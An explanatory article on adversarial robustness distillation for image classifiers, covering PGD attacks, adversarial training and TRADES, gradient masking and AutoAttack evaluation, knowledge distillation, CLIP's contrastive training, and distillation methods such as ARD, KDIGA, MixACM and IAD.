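# Transferring adversarial robustness by distillation, and why it becomes costly for vision-language models such as CLIP

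## Adversarial examples, adversarial training, distillation and CLIP

Adversarial robustness distillation trains a small image classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a classifier gets wrong. The small classifier (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher) that already withstands such images. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for networks meant to run on phones and other weak hardware. The method works on standard image benchmarks if a robust teacher exists. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, making a robust teacher is itself a large expense.

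### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An image classifier maps pixel values to one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an adversarial example is another image z that the classifier assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and whose pixel values are all in the legal range.

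The distance is usually the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight in either direction. This budget is standard for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, 4/255 is common.

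Classifiers without special training fail completely at these budgets. Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 94.75% of unmodified test images (its clean accuracy), but 0.0% after each image was attacked (its robust accuracy).

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for every pixel value, which direction of change makes the classifier more wrong. PGD takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

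$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, y the correct class and α the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

If one colour value is 100 in the original image and the budget is 8/255, the value may range from 92 to 108. With a step of 2/255, a value that has reached 107 and has a positive gradient moves to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and each step updates all of them using one gradient calculation. PGD-K means K of these steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget.

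The loss has many separate peaks, so such a simple search might not find the worst image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture holds up fairly well for the networks they trained but badly for some others.

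### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs a new PGD attack against the network's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Every PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is why the method has a reputation for being slow.

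On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a wide ResNet 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Points lie on a line divided into intervals of width ε, and the correct class alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly makes no mistakes on clean points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

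Their training method, TRADES, starts from an identity. Robust error equals natural error (mistakes on clean images) plus boundary error (images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary). The loss has a term for each:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalises the network for changing its output when the image changes slightly, without using the label. The weight β sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and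 50.64% at β = 5. With a larger network and β = 6, they reached 84.92% and 56.61%, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the Mądry model under the same kind of attack.

Robust overfitting explains much of that nine-point gain. In this failure, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. This rarely happens in ordinary deep learning, where practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

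The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop early and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published TRADES result, which had also relied on an early checkpoint. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, later compared the two methods using early stopping for both and still found TRADES about one point ahead (51.91% against 50.80%).

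### Measuring robustness

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, a kind of black-box attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples against another network and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks are much weaker. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under white-box PGD-7. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images made by running the same attack against an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on images made against an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its accuracy on clean images. High accuracy on transferred examples is therefore poor evidence that a network would withstand a white-box attack.

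A white-box attack can also make a model look more robust than it is, because PGD depends on useful gradients. A defence that removes or scrambles those gradients stops PGD from finding adversarial examples without eliminating them, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry-style adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

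Masking can also arise from the scale of the logits alone. Multiplying every logit by a thousand doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it brings the probability of the chosen class so close to one that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work again. In a more extreme case, a model had 89.48% accuracy under a strong PGD variant using the cross-entropy but 0.00% under their full set of attacks.

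Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail to reach 100% success
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

Researchers began treating the list of signs of gradient obfuscation as a test for defences to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still obfuscate gradients.

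AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is the more practical way to test robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

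AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test and became the common way to compare defenses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reported AutoAttack accuracy for more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Any measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound, because an untried attack might lower it. Accuracies measured under different attacks are also not interchangeable. The TRADES network that scored 56.61% under PGD-20 scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, a gap about as large as many improvements reported in this field.

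### Why small networks gain less

A robust classifier has to keep every image within the perturbation budget of a training image on the same side of the decision boundary, so it must separate boxes around the training points, where an ordinary classifier only has to separate the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues argued that this takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a network with more capacity. When they trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of those networks produced accurate classifiers.

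The penalty is milder at realistic sizes. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for three networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2, designed for phones, reached 47.17%, ResNet-18 reached 49.23% and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 reached 53.08%. Under ordinary training, the clean accuracies of MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-34-10 are only about two points apart, so small size hurts robustness more than clean accuracy. However, large increases in size can bring only small gains in robustness. Gowal and colleagues found that going from 36 million to 186 million parameters raised robust accuracy under plain adversarial training from 50.80% to 52.91%.

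Robustness distillation tries to recover these few points. Goldblum and colleagues report that running a WideResNet teacher takes about 70 times as many arithmetic operations as running a MobileNetV2 student. Someone with enough compute to use the teacher only during training would like to deploy a student that is equally robust.

### Distillation and soft labels

Knowledge distillation predates its use for robustness. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed training a small network on the class probabilities of a large network, the teacher, either alone or together with the correct labels. A hard label assigns probability one to the correct class and zero to the rest, while a soft label is the teacher's full distribution. In the paper's example, a BMW image has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller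 chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

Those small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss unless something enlarges them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph of a car are 8 for car, 4 for truck and 0 for carrot.

| Class | Hard label | Soft label, τ = 1 | Soft label, τ = 4 |
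|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

Suppose one student at τ = 4 reproduces the last column exactly, while a second also gives the car 0.665 but swaps the other two probabilities, with 0.090 for truck and 0.245 for carrot. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the hard label, so training on that label favors neither. Against the soft label, the first student's KL divergence is zero and the second's is 0.155, because the soft label also records that this car looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

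The usual distillation loss combines both kinds of label, with S for the student, T for the teacher and a superscript for the temperature:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x)\right)$$

In this formula, α is a weight between the two terms, not a step size. The factor τ² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the second term by about the same factor. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

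On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network trained alone made 146 test errors and a large one made 67. The small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's soft labels. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After a correction to one bias term, the small network still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, although its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the soft labels gave to 3 on images of other digits.

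The first attempt to use distillation as a defence, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), proposed distilling at a high temperature to make a network harder to attack. Goldblum and colleagues note that later attacks broke this defence, and they attribute its apparent robustness to gradient masking. The scale of the logits could plausibly explain the masking. A network that learns to match its targets at a high temperature needs large logits, which push the probabilities close to zero and one at a temperature of 1.

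The teacher in that scheme had no robustness to transfer. Zi and colleagues call the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher "robust soft labels", and point out that TRADES already contains a form of distillation. The second term of its loss trains the network's output on an attacked image to match its output on the clean image, so the network acts as its own teacher. Robustness distillation uses a stronger network as the teacher instead.

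### CLIP

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, CLIP has no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained it on images and the text found with them on the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that output vectors of the same length. Training moves an image's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

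For a batch of N pairs, the training program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image i and every text j, an N-by-N grid in which only the N entries on the diagonal are true pairs. The contrastive loss treats each row and each column of the grid as a classification problem:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left(\log p_i + \log q_i\right)$$

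Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to the right text among all the texts, given image i, and q_i is the probability that it gives to the right image among all the images, given text i. The temperature τ works as it does in distillation, except that it is learned. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each image with its correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

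CLIP uses this same matching to classify images. To sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and runs the prompts through the text encoder. The image encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. A softmax over the similarities gives probabilities. The text vectors serve as a classifier's final layer, so changing the classes requires only new prompts. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the target dataset.

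The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Accuracy depends on the wording of the prompts. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("crane" in ImageNet can mean the bird or the machine), and using the template sentence together with averaging over 80 phrasings added almost five percentage points. Zero-shot CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, counting objects and detecting tumours in tissue.

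Radford and colleagues also describe CLIP as more robust than comparable ImageNet models to natural shifts in the data, such as a change in the style or source of the pictures. This is separate from resistance to adversarial examples. PGD works on CLIP as it does on any other classifier, because the probabilities over the prompts are a differentiable function of the pixels.

CLIP is harder to defend. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it needs a correct class for every image, but CLIP's pre-training data has only captions, so attacks during adversarial pre-training have to maximize some version of the contrastive loss instead. Distillation is also more complicated. A CIFAR-10 teacher produces one soft label with ten entries for each image, whereas a CLIP teacher produces a different soft label for each list of texts the image is compared with. A student that matches the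 teacher on one list may not match it on another.

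## How much robustness a student inherits from clean distillation

In clean distillation, the student is trained only on unmodified images. Training involves no attacks against the student, so one robust teacher could be used to train many robust students, each with roughly the compute of ordinary training. In published experiments, students trained this way have inherited anywhere from none to nearly all of the teacher's robustness.

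### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, uses two networks of the same size. The first trains on hard labels at a high temperature. The second trains on the first one's soft labels at the same temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1. The paper reported that this reduced the success rate of an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), written by two of the scheme's inventors, reported that the scheme also withstood the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD.

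Defensive distillation's protection came from the scale of the logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. At that scale, the gradient usually rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before the softmax and made two other minor changes to the attack. The distilled network then assigned the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of MNIST images, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security.

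Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced an attack for each of three distance measures, and all three attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the logits were rescaled, and they could not explain why.

### Clean distillation from a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues confirmed that a student gains no robustness from a teacher that has none, like the one in defensive distillation. When they distilled an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2, the student had 93.53% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. They then tried adversarially trained teachers, leaving the correct labels out of the student's loss. The table gives their results for MobileNetV2 students under PGD-20 at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with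 100 classes.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher clean | Teacher robust | Student clean | Student robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 59.9% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

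The first row is the encouraging result and the best known, but its student is still almost nine points less robust than a MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained adversarially without a teacher (46.90%). In the second row, the teacher is slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, yet the student has almost no robustness, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher than the teacher's.

A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs can hardly beat the teacher by eight points unless those outputs are more accurate on the training images than on the test images. The WideResNet had probably fitted its training images so closely that its soft labels were almost hard labels. Training on these soft labels would then be close to ordinary training, which gives an accurate network with no robustness.

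Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with the weight α support this explanation. Using the ResNet-18 teacher, they gave the correct label a small weight in the student's loss. A 1% weight lowered robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a 5% weight lowered it to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. The robustness seems to depend on the small probabilities in the soft label, and a little hard-label training overrides them.

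The 38.21% is also an upper bound, because PGD-20 is a fairly weak test. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) repeated clean distillation at Goldblum and colleagues' temperature of 30, with ResNet-50 students and a limit on the perturbation's overall (l2) length. The students looked fairly robust when the attack used a temperature of 1, but their accuracy fell sharply at 30, which suggests the same masking as in defensive distillation. They report 20.89% robust accuracy for a student whose teacher had 47.67%, and 2.83% for one whose teacher had 51.15%.

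Masking by large logits probably does not explain all of the earlier result. Goldblum and colleagues also trained a student at a temperature of 1, which does not push the logits to grow, and it still reached 35.44%. However, *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reported 0% accuracy under AutoAttack for clean distillation into a WideResNet. The paper's loss apparently gave the correct labels a 5% weight, which alone may have removed most of the robustness.

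### Why agreement on the images is not enough

A distillation loss of zero means the student and teacher give the same output on every training image. It does not restrict how fast the student's output changes as the input moves away from a training image.

Suppose a student matches its teacher's logits on a clean image, so the distillation loss is zero, and both give the correct class a logit 2 higher than that of its nearest rival. If the networks are roughly linear nearby, the worst perturbation within a budget ε lowers this margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a teacher for which this sum is 20 still has a margin of 1.37 after the attack. If the sum is 100 for the student, its margin falls to −1.14 and it misclassifies the image.

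The soft label gives ten numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, while the gradients of the ten logits with respect to the pixels contain 30,720. Neighbouring training images and data augmentation supply some of the missing information. When Goldblum and colleagues removed random crops and flips from training, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 32.05%. Keeping the crops and flips and adding adversarial examples made against the teacher raised it only from 38.21% to 38.33%, perhaps because the student and teacher are vulnerable to different perturbations.

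The same gap appears in other kinds of models. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compared a distilled image generator with its teacher and found that the mismatch in their outputs did not predict the mismatch in their derivatives. The derivative mismatch varied between cases by a factor of more than 100.

### Matching the gradients as well

If the student's slopes are the problem, the loss can include them. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, proposed knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA:

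$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \lambda_2\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x)\right) + \lambda_3\left\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)\right\|_2$$

The first two terms are ordinary distillation. The third penalises the distance between the teacher's and student's gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels. This takes one gradient per network on the clean image and a second differentiation through the student's gradient to update its weights, but no attack loop.

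Shao and colleagues prove that if the teacher keeps its prediction under every perturbation up to size δ around every image in the dataset, the student does too. They make two assumptions:

- **Perfect student:** the student's loss, including all three terms, is exactly zero on every image.
- **Local linearity:** both networks are linear throughout the region in which the teacher is robust.

Zero loss makes the two networks' outputs equal at x and, according to the proof, their gradients too. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at a point are identical, so the student makes the same prediction as the teacher throughout the region.

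The perfect-student assumption excludes every real student, since training never brings the loss to exactly zero. It also conflicts with the proof itself. Writing p for the predicted probabilities and z for the logits, the gradient in the third term is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A cross-entropy of zero requires p to equal the hard label, which makes this gradient zero however steep the logits are. Matching it would then reveal nothing about the student's slopes. The proof avoids this by assuming that p differs from the hard label, which contradicts a cross-entropy of zero. Dropping the first term of the loss would remove the contradiction.

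The argument has a further gap when there are more than two classes, because equal loss gradients fix only one weighted sum of the logit gradients. For a photograph of a car, the student's truck logit could rise faster than the teacher's in some direction while its carrot logit rises more slowly, so the differences cancel in the sum. The truck logit could then overtake the car logit in the student but not in the teacher. Shao and colleagues state that the differences cannot cancel, but this does not follow from their assumptions. The argument works with two classes because the sum then determines the gradient of the margin.

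Local linearity fails by a wide margin at the usual budget of 8/255. Shao and colleagues measured how far each network's loss departs from a straight-line prediction within that distance of CIFAR-10 test images, and found a departure of 10.3 for a clean-distilled student and 4.9 for a KDIGA student. A ten-class classifier that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so a departure of 4.9 is easily large enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. Shao and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the teacher's and student's losses that needs neither assumption, but the bound includes these departures, so it is too loose to guarantee correct predictions here.

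KDIGA helps in practice. With a TRADES WideResNet as the teacher (56.68% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255), a MobileNetV2 student reached 17.81% with KDIGA, 5.97% with clean distillation and 20.73% with adversarial distillation, which trains the student on attacked images. At 4/255, the figures were 30.16%, 12.55% and 49.49% respectively. The setup favors KDIGA because all three losses weighted the correct labels and the teacher's predictions equally, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial distillation is more robust without the label term.

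On ImageNet, they distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 and tested both on 1,000 images with AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.003 (about 0.8/255), the student had 31.9% robust accuracy and the teacher 42.5%. At 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the student had 3.9% and the teacher 30.0%. One would expect this from matching slopes only at the centre of the region, because the match is useful close to the image and gets worse farther out. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* had already noted that penalising sensitivity to infinitesimal changes only constrains a network very near its training examples.

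Some of KDIGA's benefit may not be inherited from the teacher. Shao and colleagues also used an ordinarily trained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) as the teacher. It had 6.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.003, while its ResNet-18 student had 25.0%. Matching a teacher's fairly small gradients probably smooths the student even when the teacher has little robustness.

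### Matching internal features

Other methods train the student to match the teacher's internal representations. In robust representation matching, Vaishnavi and colleagues train the student on clean images to reproduce the output of the teacher's penultimate layer, which the last layer uses to compute the logits. They argue that an accurate teacher's final outputs are too close to the correct labels to carry much extra information. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-50 student with a ResNet-18 teacher reached 48.67% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, compared with 48.38% for standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower.

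This student was larger than its teacher, and the method worked much less well when the student was smaller or simpler. With a ResNet-50 teacher and the l2 budget, a ResNet-50 student had 47.54% robust accuracy, but a simpler VGG11 had only 23.74%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a small AlexNet student of a ResNet-50 had 51.72%, while an adversarially trained AlexNet had 75.24%. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks have trouble learning a complex teacher's features.

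MixACM, the method of Awais and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's features throughout the network. A convolutional network's layers contain many channels, each responding to a different visual pattern. At the end of each block of layers, MixACM takes the highest value in each channel, normalises the resulting list, and penalises the distance between the student's list and the teacher's. It does this on mixup images, which are weighted averages of two training images, so the student is also trained to match the teacher between the training points.

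A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reached 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack and 90.76% on clean images, while TRADES gave the same architecture 53.08% and 84.92%. This is the strongest evidence that a student can become robust without training on attacked images. Most of the robustness comes from the channel term, which alone gave 48.38% under PGD-100, compared with 0.21% for soft labels alone and 56.65% for the full method. Awais and colleagues support the use of mixup with a theorem, but it covers only two-class problems and fully connected students with the same structure as their teachers.

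MixACM also fails on very small students. A student with about 12% of its teacher's parameters had 36.95% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 48.11% for adversarial training. With 0.21% of the parameters, accuracy was 1.15% for MixACM and 38.85% for adversarial training. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, say that methods which match gradients or features on clean inputs "inherently sacrifice robustness" to avoid the computation PGD requires. That claim is too strong for MixACM's large students, but it fits the small ones, and people usually distill to get a small model.

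An adversarially trained teacher may not need to process attacked images during distillation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses distillation in certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. The method needed a robust teacher to work well, but on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, the teacher's features on clean images produced better students than its features on attacked ones.

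## Adversarial distillation: the methods and their loss functions

In adversarial distillation, the student trains on adversarial examples made against its own current weights, as in adversarial training, but its target is the teacher's soft label instead of the correct class. Goldblum and colleagues introduced the basic version, adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Most later methods keep its structure but change the inner loss, which the attack raises, the outer loss, which training lowers, or both.

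### One training step of ARD

ARD solves the following problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^{\tau}(x+\delta)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\left(S_\theta^{\tau}(x+\delta), y\right)$$

Training changes only the student's weights θ and leaves the teacher T fixed. Goldblum and colleagues set α to 1 in most of their experiments, which removes the correct label from the outer loss.

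For each batch, the training program first attacks the student. It starts from a random perturbation within the 8/255 limit and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 to increase the student's cross-entropy with the correct class. The attack does not use the teacher. The program then computes the KL divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked image, and updates the student's weights to reduce it.

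Suppose the teacher assigns a clean photograph of a car probabilities of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for carrot, while the student assigns the attacked version 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each student logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The ARD update therefore pushes the car logit up with a strength of 0.4, pushes the truck logit down equally strongly, and leaves the carrot logit alone. In ordinary adversarial training, the target is 1, 0 and 0, so the strengths are 0.7 up for car, 0.6 down for truck and 0.1 down for carrot. Adversarial training keeps pushing the car logit up until the student is certain that the attacked image is a car, whereas ARD stops when the student's probability for car reaches the teacher's 0.7.

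A student with zero ARD loss would reproduce the teacher's clean output at every point the attack reaches. Clean distillation does not constrain the student's output around a training image in this way.

With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, ARD gave a MobileNetV2 student 50.22% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 79.47% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was 38.21% with clean distillation from the same teacher and 46.90% with adversarial training without a teacher. ARD's advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, where clean distillation transferred almost no robustness. An ARD student reached 27.64% robust accuracy there, close to its teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% of an adversarially trained MobileNetV2.

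The CIFAR-10 student is also more robust than its teacher, which had 44.46%. This doesn't require a larger or better teacher. Goldblum and colleagues distilled the ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, which reached 51.21%. Some of this seven-point gain is probably due to the teacher being weak. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) also used ResNet-18 for both networks, but took each teacher from the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. ARD then raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.70% to 48.05% with an adversarially trained teacher, and from 49.47% to 49.92% with a TRADES teacher.

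Adding a correct-label term to the loss reduces robustness much less in ARD than in clean distillation. With a TRADES WideResNet teacher and no label term, the MobileNetV2 student had 50.42% robust accuracy. A 5% label weight lowered this only to 46.28%, whereas the same weight had removed most of a clean-distilled student's robustness. A 50% weight lowered the ARD student's robust accuracy to 13.09%. Training with a weaker attack also reduces robustness. With four PGD steps instead of ten, the student had 46.49% robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy rose from 82.63% to 84.28%.

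### What the later methods change

In the table, x′ is the attacked image x + δ. The attack adjusts δ to raise the inner loss, and training changes the student's weights to lower the outer loss. The formulas omit temperatures.

| Method | Inner loss (attack) | Outer loss (training) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE(S(x′), y) | α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − α) CE(S(x), y) |
| IAD | CE(S(x′), y) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − w) KL(S(x) ‖ S(x′)) |
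| RSLAD | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) | α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x′)) + (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) |
| AdaAD | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) |
| IGDM, added to AdaAD | KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) | AdaAD's loss + γ D(T(x + δ) − T(x − δ), S(x + δ) − S(x − δ)) |

Zhu and colleagues proposed **introspective adversarial distillation (IAD)** after noticing that the teacher classifies fewer of the student's adversarial examples correctly as training goes on. The teacher trained only against attacks on itself, while the attacks on the student get harder as the student improves. IAD therefore adds the student's own output on clean inputs as another target, the same self-distillation term that TRADES uses.

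The self-distillation term has a weight of 1 − w, where w is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image, raised to a small power (0.1 in the main experiments). If that probability is 0.5, w is 0.93 and the weight is 0.07. If it falls to 0.01, the weight rises to 0.37. Zhu and colleagues keep w at 1 for the first 60 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, because the student's own output is not yet a useful target. Zi and colleagues write the loss slightly differently, with the teacher's term multiplied by w.

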